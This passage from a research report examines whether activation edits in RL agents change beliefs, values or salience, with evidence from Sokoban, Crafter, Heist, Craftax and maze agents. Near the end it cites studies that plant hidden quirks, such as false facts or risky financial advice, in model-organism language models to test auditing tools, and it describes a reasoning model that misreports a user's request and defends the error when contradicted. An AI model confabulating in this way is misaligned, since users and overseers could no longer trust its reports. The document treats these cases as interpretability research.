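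Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show what to edit. The algorithm uses the policy without examining its activations. If the policy were a table listing a good action for every history and goal, the algorithm would recover the figure of 0.8 from the table, but no entry would contain it. To make the agent act as if the probability were 0.3, an experimenter would have to rewrite every entry that depends on it. Richens and colleagues note that a capable network's activations must also encode the world model, since the policy is a function of them. But the activations could encode it collectively, across all goals, without any layer or direction holding the probability. Richens and colleagues also caution that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

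The theorem also assumes the agent's goal is known. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and a goal. Each method requires two of the three, but someone with an edit of unknown type knows only how the policy changed.

For a goal-conditioned agent, however, the experimenter sets the goal, so the algorithm could help check a label. The experimenter would offer the same bets before and after an edit. If the switching points move from those for a probability of 0.8 to those for 0.3, and do so whichever goal contains the bet, the edit has acted as an edit to the agent's beliefs about dynamics. Richens and colleagues provide some support for this use by showing that the algorithm recovers an agent's world model, accurate or not, if the agent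 performs well by that model's standards. Nobody appears to have applied the algorithm to an edited agent.

### What the Crafter critic has learned

Naderi and colleagues, whose Crafter critic valued a diamond more when the agent had the right pickaxe, also tested whether it valued water and food according to need. For health h and an internal water level r, they computed

Δ(h, r) = V(water in view) − V(no water in view)

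The difference should be largest when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health. It was positive and larger than in the other three combinations of thirst and health in 82% of 9,473 states. The equivalent test for food succeeded in 83% of 9,692 states. Four unrelated random numbers would meet the same condition about 23% of the time.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model. The critic has clearly learned that water matters more to a thirsty agent, but it could have learned this without predicting what happens when the agent drinks. It returns a single number that combines what will happen with how much it is worth. The experiments also changed the agent's observation rather than its activations, so they don't show where in the network an experimenter could edit the belief that water is nearby.

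The same agent provides a natural example of behavior that is hard to label. In 69% of the 10,000 test episodes, it ended the game by walking into lava. The reward scheme suggests that it did so to avoid future losses, although an observer might conclude that it hadn't learned that lava is deadly. The agent receives −0.1 for each point of health it loses and +0.1 for each point it regains, but later rewards count for less. Losing a point now and regaining it ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Once the agent has collected nearly everything, carrying on can therefore be worse than stopping, and walking into lava ends the game without a penalty. The critic's estimate of future reward was negative in 72% of cases just before the agent stepped into the lava.

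When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it no longer did this. That supports the explanation based on value but doesn't rule out the other, because the penalty would also have trained the agent more strongly to recognize lava. In the remaining 28% of cases, the critic didn't predict a loss, so some of those deaths may have been mistakes.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

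The most detailed evidence about what happens inside an end-to-end policy comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Several groups have studied the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network with three convolutional layers that runs three times before each move. Its designers gave it no world model or planning procedure, but it solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move.

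Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Probes of the network's activations did far better than probes of the raw observation. The decoded directions usually formed routes, which became more accurate when the agent had to wait before moving.

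Bush and colleagues then edited activations to change the agent's route. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. The agent normally takes the short route. At each step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or box had moved on. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

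| Edited route | Vectors used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | From random probes of similar size | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | From random probes of similar size | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between random probes. This is a good reason to include several random edits of every kind.

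In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar edits on difficult standard levels. A probe for the direction of box movements scored 86.4 out of 100 on prediction (F1), and editing along it produced the intended move in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. A probe for the agent's own direction scored 72.3, but editing along it worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous measure. A probe can therefore predict the agent's actions from information that has little influence on them.

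These experiments show that the network holds a plan and acts on it, but a plan is neither a belief nor a value. A driver who decides to take the coast road hasn't necessarily learned anything new about the highway or come to dislike it. Adding "never" to the short route could mean that the route is blocked, that it is unpleasant, or that the agent won't use it. The last reading fits best, because Bush and colleagues defined the probe's labels by the agent's future movements. In this report's terms, the edit is therefore closer to a salience edit than to the other two kinds, though "neither" would also be a reasonable label.

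### Where the Sokoban agent keeps its values

We might expect an agent that chooses between plans to store a score for each. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to look for such a score in a network and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, traced the network's weights and found something that works like a score. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as "path channels". A high activation in one of these at a given square means that the agent or a box should leave that square in the channel's direction. When they replaced the path channels' activations with values that carried no memory of earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did this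 to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels. Editing the channels for box and agent movements changed the agent's move as intended 88.1% of the time.

The network builds a route square by square, forward from a box and backward from a target. The weights that do this encode where each move leads. *Interpreting learned search* and its later version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, both describe these weights as part of a transition model. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along the route and can erase it. If two routes leave a box in different directions, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

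The size of an activation therefore determines which route the network keeps, as a value would, but the same activation also encodes the route itself. An experimenter who increases it makes the network both favor that route and commit to it. A value edit should instead make an outcome more attractive wherever it occurs and whatever route leads to it.

The score also doesn't correspond to the reward the agent trained on. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so longer routes should score lower, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't represent length. The agent tends to choose short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two routes. An observer might suppose that the agent had stopped penalizing long routes, although no stored penalty for length had changed.

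Beliefs are easier to find. Eight channels mostly record the positions of targets, and some also record boxes or the agent. Changing one of these channels so that a target appears elsewhere would be a plausible belief edit, and the experimenter could compare the result with the network's behavior in a real level that has the target there. A belief about how the world responds to moves would be harder to edit, because the network stores that knowledge in its weights. An activation edit can change how the network applies the knowledge in one case, but it can't change the knowledge.

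Even the target channels don't fully show whether the network has separate beliefs and values. Every target in Sokoban earns the same reward, so "there is a target here" and "it is good to push a box here" are always true together, and training didn't favor representing them separately.

### An agent with no detectable goal

Sokoban has only one overall aim. A more varied game might be more likely to produce a separate record of the agent's current goal. In preliminary, informally published work, a researcher looked for such a record in an agent trained on Craftax, a game in the style of Crafter. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps.

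The researcher trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict which of several goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation were just as accurate. The agent's surroundings and inventory usually make it clear what to do next, so a probe can predict the goal even if the agent doesn't represent it. When the researcher used the probes' directions as steering vectors, the agent did not pursue the intended goals.

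This is evidence against one kind of representation. A goal could still exist in a non-linear form, or in a direction that the probe missed because other information predicted the goal equally well. To rule that out, an experimenter would need situations where two agents see the same thing but pursue different goals, and this agent's training included few such situations.

Changing the weights worked much better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, and then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy's performance on the new reward.

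The transplanted weights could hold the agent's values, but they could equally strengthen a reflex such as "if there is a cow nearby, attack it", without evaluating any outcome. The researcher favored an interpretation of the second kind and found no sign of long-term reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal. Each goal also seemed to have its own set of weights, rather than sharing a common set that an experimenter could direct toward any goal. The new rewards were mostly for things the agent had already learned to do, so the transplants didn't test whether it could pursue something unfamiliar.

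A transplant could help an experimenter make an activation edit, though it isn't one itself. The experimenter could run the original and transplanted agents on the same observations to see which activations the new weights change, as when comparing two DreamerV3 actors. The edit's label would be no more certain than it is for DreamerV3, for the same reason.

### An agent with a fixed order of targets

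The key-collecting agent from Procgen's Heist game nearly always goes for the blue key first. It might prefer blue, represent the game as being at the stage when the blue key is due, or follow a habit that involves neither a preference nor such a representation.

The network's activations don't distinguish these possibilities. The same channels respond to every target, with no separate channel for each key, and their average activation depends on which target is present. When researchers placed each target in turn at the end of the same corridor, the channels' activity over time was almost identical apart from this difference in average, with mean correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two layers they examined.

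Strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. In a maze with four arms, researchers set these activations to zero in three arms, and the agent went to the fourth every time. The edit may have stopped the agent from registering anything in those three arms, or from considering them worth visiting. When the researchers shuffled the targets among the arms, the agent still avoided whichever arms they had edited, so the edit applied to locations rather than to particular targets. This network seems to use the same signal to represent that something is in a location and to send the agent there.

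Linear probes found some division between layers. In three of the middle layers, they identified the next target with 97% to 99% accuracy, while probes for the direction of travel did best in a later layer, at 67%. So the network computes its next target before its direction of travel. But a layer can encode which target comes next without encoding how much each target is worth, so this division doesn't reveal a separate part for values.

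### Looking for modules in directions

The search so far has mostly been for channels, but a network might keep its beliefs and values apart in some other way. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that a network can separate two functions even when every neuron contributes to both. Suppose one function depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and another on their difference. Both neurons contribute to both functions, but an experimenter can change the sum without changing the difference.

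To find such combinations, they multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

Training adjusts the matrix Q so that z_A is useful for function A and z_B for function B, while z_rest holds whatever remains. The experiments compare three kinds of matrix for Q. A permutation only sorts neurons into groups, an orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activations, and an invertible matrix can also stretch them within limits. Each part is then set to zero in turn while the network runs. The two functions are separate if removing z_A harms A but not B, and removing z_B harms B but not A.

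In recurrent networks trained on 11 small cognitive tasks, Saha and colleagues tested two tasks with little in common. One required responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other required judging which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored the separation between the tasks on an index where 0 means no selective damage. In networks with one kind of activation function, selecting individual neurons gave 0.59. In networks with another kind, it gave 0.00, so looking only at individual neurons would have missed the separation that appeared with an orthogonal matrix (0.37) or an invertible one (0.47).

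This is a good reason not to conclude from the Heist or Sokoban channels that beliefs and values are inseparable. But the method can't find a policy's value part on its own, because the experimenter has to name both functions in advance and supply data that distinguish them. For vision models, Saha and colleagues used pairs of pictures with the same content in different styles, and pairs with different content in the same style. The equivalent for a maze would be pairs with the same layout and different goals, and pairs with different layouts and the same goal. The second kind is easy to make, but the first is impossible for an agent that has only ever pursued cheese.

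Even with suitable pairs, the damage test needs adapting. The two cognitive tasks have separate scores, so an experimenter can tell which one was harmed, but a mouse that doesn't know where the cheese is and a mouse that doesn't want it will both fail to reach it. Telling these failures apart would require other tests, such as adding a second piece of cheese in plain view. Swapping z_A between two runs would also be more informative than setting it to zero, because a real belief edit should produce a particular new belief, not just remove the old one. For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues checked the separation by retrieving similar examples from each part, which doesn't show that the network uses the parts independently.

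### When almost any translation fits

More generally, a search method that can learn could "find" separate beliefs and values in a network that has neither. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough translation can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

A small example shows how this can happen. A mouse sees cheese on the left or right, and a lamp that shows whether today's cheese is good or bad. It should go toward good cheese and away from bad cheese. One activation in the network takes these values:

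| Cheese | Lamp | Correct action | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Good | Left | 1.1 |
| Right | Bad | Left | 1.2 |
| Right | Good | Right | 2.1 |
| Left | Bad | Right | 2.2 |

The network goes left if the activation is below 1.5 and right otherwise, so the direction is already determined by this stage. The small differences within each pair don't change it.

Suppose the translation is a list that maps 1.1 to "cheese on the left, good", 1.2 to "cheese on the right, bad", and so on. The experimenter replaces 1.1 with 2.1 to move the represented cheese from left to right while keeping it good. The mouse goes right, as an agent with separate beliefs and values would. Every other swap works too, so the translation gets a perfect score even though the activation contains only a decision and some leftover noise.

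This mistake doesn't occur with a linear translation. Moving the cheese from left to right requires adding 1.0 when the lamp signals "good" and subtracting 1.0 when it signals "bad", so no single direction represents "cheese on the right". If a network represented position and worth in separate directions, the same shift would work for both signals.

Another reply to Sutter and colleagues is to test the translation on new cases. If another maze produces an activation of 1.15, the list has no entry for it, and the output of a flexible function fitted to the four known values would be a guess. A translation that reads a real record of the cheese's position should also work in mazes that weren't used to fit it. Success in those mazes makes a spurious match less likely but doesn't rule one out, particularly if the new mazes resemble the old ones.

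Another safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the trained network matches the belief-and-value model in 95% of swaps and the untrained one in 93%, the match is very weak evidence about what the network learned. Experimenters could make this comparison more informative by reporting both networks' scores for each of the three kinds of matrix that Saha and colleagues use, which would show how much freedom the translation needs before the match appears.

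Richens and colleagues raise a separate objection to tests that edit a network's record of the world and check whether its behavior changes to match. They argue that assuming an agent will respond consistently to such edits already assumes that it has a causal world model, so using that assumption to prove it has one risks circular reasoning. An experimenter can avoid this by testing whether the responses are consistent and counting the failures. The reasoning becomes circular again if the experimenter keeps only the edits that behaved like belief edits and then cites them as evidence that the network has beliefs.

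### Policies for which the question has an answer

Asking whether an edit changes a belief or a value makes most sense for a policy that takes its goal as an input and has trained on many combinations of goals and scenes. As with the modular agents, the goals and scenes have to vary independently during training. The experimenter can show the policy the same maze with a different goal, or a different maze with the same goal, record how each change affects its activations, and compare an unknown edit with both. If the policy also handles goals that take many steps, the theorem of Richens and colleagues gives a reason to expect that it has learned how its environment works, though the theorem doesn't show where that knowledge is stored.

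In a policy trained on a single goal, a "belief" label is easier to check than a "value" label, because some belief edits can be compared with a real change in the environment. If an edit is supposed to make the maze agent represent the cheese in a new place, researchers can move the cheese there and see whether the unedited agent behaves the same way. No change to the maze gives a similar comparison for an edit that is supposed to make the agent care less about cheese. The nearest substitute is a copy of the agent retrained with a different reward, but the copy may differ in what it detects as well as in what it pursues.

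The Sokoban agent also has a single goal, but it has a plan as well, which an experimenter can edit separately from its record of where things are. A classifier for agents like this should have a label for plan edits. Without one, it would have to label them salience edits or "neither", or it might mislabel them as value edits because they change which route the agent prefers.

If a policy is made up mostly of reflexes, as the Craftax agent may be, "neither" will be the only correct label for many edits. An experimenter can't tell in advance which policies these are, since the same network may keep a usable record of one object and respond to another by reflex. The experimenter therefore has to decide for each edit, over a stated range of situations. If neither a changed fact nor a changed reward predicts the edited agent's behavior across that range, the correct label is "neither".

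## Testing whether the labels carry over

A search of papers posted since January 2025 finds no study that trains a classifier on labeled edits to modular agents and then applies it to an end-to-end policy. Applying a classifier trained on PlaNet edits directly to the maze agent wouldn't show much, because there are no ground-truth labels for the maze agent's edits. If the classifier labeled half of them as value edits, nobody could tell how many of those labels were right.

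An experimenter could instead move away from PlaNet in five steps, with the labels becoming slightly less certain at each step. The step at which accuracy drops would suggest the cause. This sequence is a proposal, but networks suited to some of the steps already exist.

### From an unfamiliar planner to a single network

The easiest test is to run the classifier on modular agents that were not in its training data. The label for each edit still comes from which module was edited, so a drop in accuracy would mean that the classifier had learned quirks of its training agents.

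*CausalDreamer*, a candidate for this test, splits the latent state into four groups by whether the agent can control them and whether they matter for reward. The agent's action feeds into only the controllable groups, and the model predicts reward from only the reward-relevant groups. When only the background of a scene changed, most of the resulting change was in the reward-irrelevant groups, but some was not, so the experimenter would still have to check each edit. The tests would also have to stay close to the training tasks, because in new environments the agent's planning was not meaningfully better than a random policy.

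The next agents still have separate parts, but the errors of one part can change another during training. In PlaNet or DreamerV3, an experimenter can control the size of this effect by multiplying the gradient that flows from the reward head into the encoder by a number κ. At κ = 0 the reward has no direct influence on the latent state, and κ = 1 is ordinary training. The edit site is the same in every copy of the agent, but as κ rises, the latent state may hold more information about reward, which makes it less certain that an edit there is a belief edit.

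A drop in accuracy is therefore ambiguous, so the experimenter has to separately count the edits that pass the checks on predicted reward and imagined futures. Suppose the classifier got 88% of edits right at κ = 0 and gets 150 of 200 right at κ = 1, or 75%. If 160 of the 200 edits pass the checks and the classifier gets 136 of those right, its accuracy on edits with valid labels is still 85%. Most of the drop comes from the 40 edits whose labels are no longer valid.

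The experimenter can distill PlaNet into a single network with no designated latent state or reward head. This student network learns to reproduce PlaNet's action probabilities from recent images. To make an edit for it, the experimenter can train a second student on an edited PlaNet and add the average difference between the two students' activations to the first student's activations, as in the proposed value edit to DreamerV3's actor. PlaNet's label carries over to this edit only if the first student, once edited, behaves like the edited PlaNet in mazes that weren't used to make the edit.

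Distillation is a limited test of a classifier that receives only behavior. Such a classifier has to give the original agent and its distilled copy the same label if they behave alike in every test. If they behave differently, the inherited label no longer applies, so a verdict that disagrees with it doesn't count as an error by the classifier. Distillation is more informative about a classifier that also receives internal measurements.

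Such a classifier may well do worse on distilled networks. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to show a known quirk, then trained students with a different architecture on those models' answers. They tried to identify the quirk with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the models they had trained directly and 16.3% of the time in the students, although the students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers.

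The remaining two steps use networks that never had separate parts. One is trained so that it must encode a known variable, and the other is an ordinary policy.

### Editing a written state

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, provide the closest evidence on networks with a known variable. They trained language models to keep a running record of a state, then edited that record inside the network.

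The model reads a list of moves and outputs the state they lead to. Each of the eight possible states has two visible bits and one hidden bit. The visible bits depend only on which moves occurred, so the model can find them by counting. The hidden bit also depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to track it move by move. Each move either flips the hidden bit or leaves it alone, depending on the visible bits. Shih and colleagues used two sets of rules, from the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈.

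Their main model was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, which they trained to write down the state after every move. They edited it at the point where it had just written the hidden bit. Let s be the true state, s̃ the same state with the hidden bit flipped, and μ(s) the average activation in state s. The edit to activation z is

z′ = z + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

where Π keeps only the part of the change that lies in a chosen 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584 dimensions. The text on the page still shows the original bit.

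Now let m be the next move. A model that computes from the edited value should write the hidden bit of m·s̃, the state that m produces from s̃. A model that ignores the edit should write the hidden bit of m·s. Shih and colleagues call the difference between these two probabilities counterfactual update selectivity:

CUS = P(next bit matches m·s̃) − P(next bit matches m·s)

The CUS runs from −1, when the model always ignores the edit, to 1, when the model always follows the edit. The model followed the edited state in 80% of cases under the Q₈ rules and 91% under the D₈ rules, giving CUS values of about 0.60 and 0.83. With random edits of the same rank, it followed the edited state in about 2% of cases.

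A high score might still come from an edit that pushes the model toward writing a particular bit. The move-swap control tests this by keeping the edited state and changing the next move. Suppose the edit changes the hidden bit from 0 to 1. If the next move flips the bit, the model should write 0, and if the next move leaves it alone, the model should write 1. If the edit just made the model favor writing 1, the model would get the first case wrong. On items where the two moves lead to different bits, the model's answer matched the move it was given more often than the other move, by 57 percentage points for Q₈ and 68 for D₈.

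Another control replaced the constructed edit with an activation recorded when the model was in state s̃, in a sequence with a different next bit. The model applied the current move in 80% of cases for Q₈ and 90% for D₈, rather than copying that bit along with the state.

Shih and colleagues trained a matched model on the same moves and final answers but left out the running record of intermediate states. The model learned the task, and the written bit could be read perfectly from its activations, as it could from the untrained model's. But both models stayed at chance in the editing test.

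A second model, Mistral-7B, followed the edited state 93% and 94% of the time. Results were more mixed when the main model generated its own record. Shih and colleagues scored only runs in which the record was correct up to the edit, which left 46% of runs for Q₈ and 77% for D₈. In these runs, the model followed the edited state at the next step 66% of the time for Q₈ and 90% for D₈. They report that Q₈ missed the 70% threshold they had set beforehand. The final answer agreed with the edited state in 72% and 85% of cases.

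These are good belief edits by the definition used here, at least for the range of sequences tested. But the model had been trained to write down its state, which made the state unusually easy to edit. For Q₈, editing a single direction in the activations was enough. In the language-model agent that Okcu and colleagues studied in a small grid, copying a low-dimensional part of the activations from another decision never produced the intended move. Ordinary policies may resemble that agent more than the trained model.

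### The same answer from a different change

Shih and colleagues then tried a common steering method, the function vector, on the Q₈ model. A function vector is an average of the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text. They chose the heads that most increased the probability of the target bit and used separate examples to set the vector's strength.

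On 400 held-out examples, the function vector produced the target bit 64.3% of the time, somewhat less often than the state edit. The two edits changed the activations in largely different directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.254, and the function vector's change was 2.19 times as large. At most 13.4% of that change's squared length lay in the subspace that held the state. Shih and colleagues don't rule out that later layers could convert it into a change of state.

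They also tested function vectors on ordinary word tasks, using one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between the activations for a prompt with correct examples and one with shuffled examples. At that length, the vectors achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of restoring the natural activations at every later layer. Scaled down to the natural length, they achieved 0.7% and 1.7%. In the past-tense model, a vector made for the other task worked about as well as the past-tense vector of the same length.

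An experimenter should report how large each edit is compared with a natural change in the same activations. For the maze agent, that means comparing the value of +5.5 in channel 55 with the values the channel takes when cheese is really at that position.

### Why this leaves value edits untested

The model in these experiments has no outcomes to choose between. Its task is to report a state, and the one right answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Shih and colleagues distinguish edits that later steps use in their computation from edits that push the output. This distinction is closer to the one between belief and salience than to the one between belief and value.

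But the move-swap control suggests a test for value edits. The experimenter would keep the edited value and change the available options instead of the next move. After an edit that makes cheese worth 1, a mouse should choose a coin worth 2 over the cheese, but should still choose the cheese over an empty arm. If the edit only turned the mouse away from cheese, it would choose the empty arm.

*Represented but Not Used* (2026) comes closer to value edits in language-model agents. It identifies changes to hidden activations that are associated with value and can alter which action an agent prefers, and tests them in a grid world and in WebShop, a simulated online store. However, an action's value depends on both where the action leads and how much that outcome is worth, so an edit to the value could be changing either.

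Belief edits in end-to-end networks may also behave differently from those in PlaNet. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an edit that overwrites a language model's representation of what the user asked for, without changing the prompt or the weights. The model then misreports the request in its reasoning and defends the mistake when contradicted. The suggested explanation is that the edit replaces the model's only record of the request, so the model has nothing to check it against. A classifier trained on PlaNet would have learned that contrary evidence corrects one-off belief edits, so it could easily misclassify an edit like this as a value edit.

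### Networks with a planted algorithm

An experimenter could test value edits in a single network by planting a value in it. Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, is the most direct way to plant an algorithm. However, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains that Tracr's networks are poor stand-ins for trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and they use only a small portion of their activations for the task.

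Interchange intervention training (IIT) plants an algorithm in a network that learns by gradient descent. The experimenter assigns each variable V of a simple model M to a group of units U in the network N. Training repeatedly picks two inputs, a base b and a source s, and makes the same swap in both models:

L_swap = Σ Loss(M(b; V ← s), N(b; U ← s))

The notation V ← s means that V takes the value it would have had on the source input. The loss is small when the network's answer after the swap matches the simple model's answer.

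Nothing in this loss concerns the units that have no assigned variable. Gupta and colleagues found that such units often affected the output in networks trained this way, even when every assigned unit behaved correctly. They therefore added a strictness loss, which swaps the unassigned units O and penalizes any change from the correct answer y:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y(b), N(b; O ← s))

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers with known algorithms, trained with both losses plus one for ordinary accuracy. For the 16 main models, swapping an assigned unit always gave the same answer as the simple model on the validation data, and swapping an unassigned one never changed the answer. Most models took one to eight hours to train on a single GPU.

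No published study appears to have used this method to plant separate beliefs and values in a policy, but the design is fairly simple. The policy would receive a picture of a maze and an instruction naming the object to pursue. The simple model would have one variable for the objects' positions and another for their worth. Swapping the units for position would then be a belief edit, and swapping those for worth would be a value edit.

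The second edit might only change what the policy takes the instruction to be. To check this, training could also require the policy to report the instruction, using a separate variable. A value edit should then change where the mouse goes but not what the policy reports.

The labels would be most reliable for the kind of edit used in training. When Gupta and colleagues set units to zero instead of swapping them, units outside the planted algorithm did affect the output. Researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable, but adding a steering vector isn't a swap either. If the classifier labeled swaps correctly but mislabeled steering vectors, the experimenter would have to check whether the vectors had acted through unassigned units before blaming the classifier.

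### How far constructed networks can stand in for ordinary ones

There is little direct evidence on whether a method that works on constructed networks also works on ordinary ones, because nobody knows the right answers for the ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues checked indirectly how realistic their constructed networks were. The networks' weights were distributed much like those of normally trained networks, and a circuit-finding method affected both kinds of network in similar ways, more so than with Tracr's networks. They also found that this method clearly beat a rival, whereas earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits researchers had worked out by hand, had found no significant difference.

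The InterpBench paper describes its benchmark as a worst-case analysis because a method that fails on such small networks, each with a single algorithm, can't be trusted on a large one. But succeeding on the small networks doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a large one, so a classifier that labels every edit to a planted policy correctly might still fail on the maze agent.

Constructed networks can also contain traces that reveal the answer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models further trained on a narrow topic, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The average change in activations over the first few words of unrelated web text was enough to reveal the topic. Adding that change to the model's activations while it wrote produced text resembling its training data. An automated investigator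 with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model also learned less of what it was meant to learn.

An edit classifier that uses internal measurements could benefit from a similar trace. If training has built one large, clean direction for the cheese's position, the classifier may easily recognize edits along that direction, but this wouldn't help it with an ordinary policy.

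Szablewski and colleagues tested how much it matters how a quirk is trained into a model. They gave each model one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. These resemble a belief, a value and a matter of salience, although the quirks are in the weights and the study doesn't classify them this way. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each method.

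How well their four tools read activations still varied widely with the training method, and the methods ranked differently from one quirk or architecture to another. Mixing in unrelated data made the activation oracle substantially worse in two of eight comparisons, substantially better in two and about the same in four, so it isn't a dependable remedy. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the variation isn't just noise. The experimenter should therefore build the network with a known variable in several ways, for instance using a written record, planted variables and distillation, and report each result separately.

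The tools also generally did best when they could compare a model with its original version. That version often doesn't exist for real models, but with activation edits the unedited network is always available.

A constructed network can match the behavior and still be unrealistic. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes also checking that the model has kept its general abilities and that its outputs and activations still look natural. The experimenter could measure how well a planted policy solves mazes without any edit, and how much its activations differ from those of a policy trained only on reward.

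### A prediction for the maze agent

The maze agent is a suitable ordinary policy for the last step because its activation edits are well known. It has no memory and chooses each move from a single image, so a one-off edit affects only one move, and an edit has to be clamped to last longer.

Contrary evidence can't distinguish edits to beliefs from edits to values in this agent. The agent has no memory, so it can't accumulate clues, and the picture already shows the real cheese at every step without undoing the edit. Hiding an object behind a screen doesn't help either, because the agent can't keep track of an object it can't see. The agent also never learned about a coin whose reward the experimenter could change.

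That leaves these tests:

| Test | How to run it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | Change the maze to match the supposed belief, and compare the unedited agent's moves with the edited agent's | A match doesn't rule out a value edit |
| New starting square | Start the mouse on another side of the target | It may start in an unfamiliar part of the maze |
| Near but far | Choose a target that is close in a straight line but a long walk away | Real cheese nearby may also attract the agent more |
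| Second cheese | Add another piece far from the edit | The agent trained with one piece |
| Changed route | Remove a wall to create a loop | Its mazes have only one route between any two squares |

PPO trained this agent, so the saved network may also include a critic, whose estimate of future reward would be a further measurement.

The prediction for channel 55 is that changing its activations makes a partial belief edit. With the real cheese removed, setting an activation to +5.5 should send the agent along much the same route as real cheese at the target, but less reliably. If the real cheese stays in the maze, the fair comparison is a maze with two pieces, because the edit doesn't erase the first one. If the edit only pulled on the next move, the agent should get stuck behind walls more often than it does with real cheese in the same place.

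Mini and colleagues report some results that fit this prediction. When they copied the eleven cheese channels from a maze with cheese near the usual corner, the agent went to the copied location. When the copied location was far from the corner, the agent usually ignored it and headed for the corner, as it often does with real cheese that far away. Swapping eleven other channels chosen at random changed the action probabilities by 0.54% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.60% when it was in the same place, so those channels showed no sign of tracking the cheese.

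Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out a value edit that made the target square itself rewarding, because the agent would take the same route. The output of a classifier that receives only behavior should therefore rule out salience for channel 55 but leave both belief and value possible.

Subtracting the cheese vector should also get the label "cannot tell", because an agent that doesn't see the cheese makes the same moves as one that is indifferent to it. Adding a second piece of cheese far away doesn't help distinguish the two, since the vector has no effect at that distance.

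A third edit is a better test. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that the agent could reach a point farther into the top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one to get a "top-right vector". Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner. They suggest that the agent tracks the "priority" of going there, which would make this a value edit. But the vector comes from a change to the walls, so it might instead make the agent represent a path as open.

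These two explanations imply different behavior in a maze where the path to the corner is already open. Believing that the path is open would change nothing there, so the agent should choose between the corner and the cheese as before. If the corner has become more valuable, the agent should choose it over the cheese more often. The test isn't perfect, because adding the vector to a signal that is already present might exaggerate that signal. Subtracting the vector didn't make the agent less likely to go to the corner, which doesn't obviously follow from either explanation.

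### Results to define in advance

The experimenter should decide how to interpret each possible result before running the classifier. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* gives a useful example of criteria for accepting an edit. A single change to the model's hidden state must produce the intended alternative future over the next 12 steps and meet registered criteria for preserving what shouldn't change, staying physically valid and being specific.

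The thresholds in this table are examples. The shortcut classifier receives only an edit's size, layer, timing and effect on general competence.

| Agent | Success | Failure | Undefined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar modular agent | Beats the shortcut classifier by at least 10 points on every new architecture | Beats it by less on any of them | The edit fails its checks |
| Jointly trained modular agent | Accuracy on edits that pass stays within 5 points of the result at κ = 0 | Accuracy on those edits falls further | The edit fails its checks |
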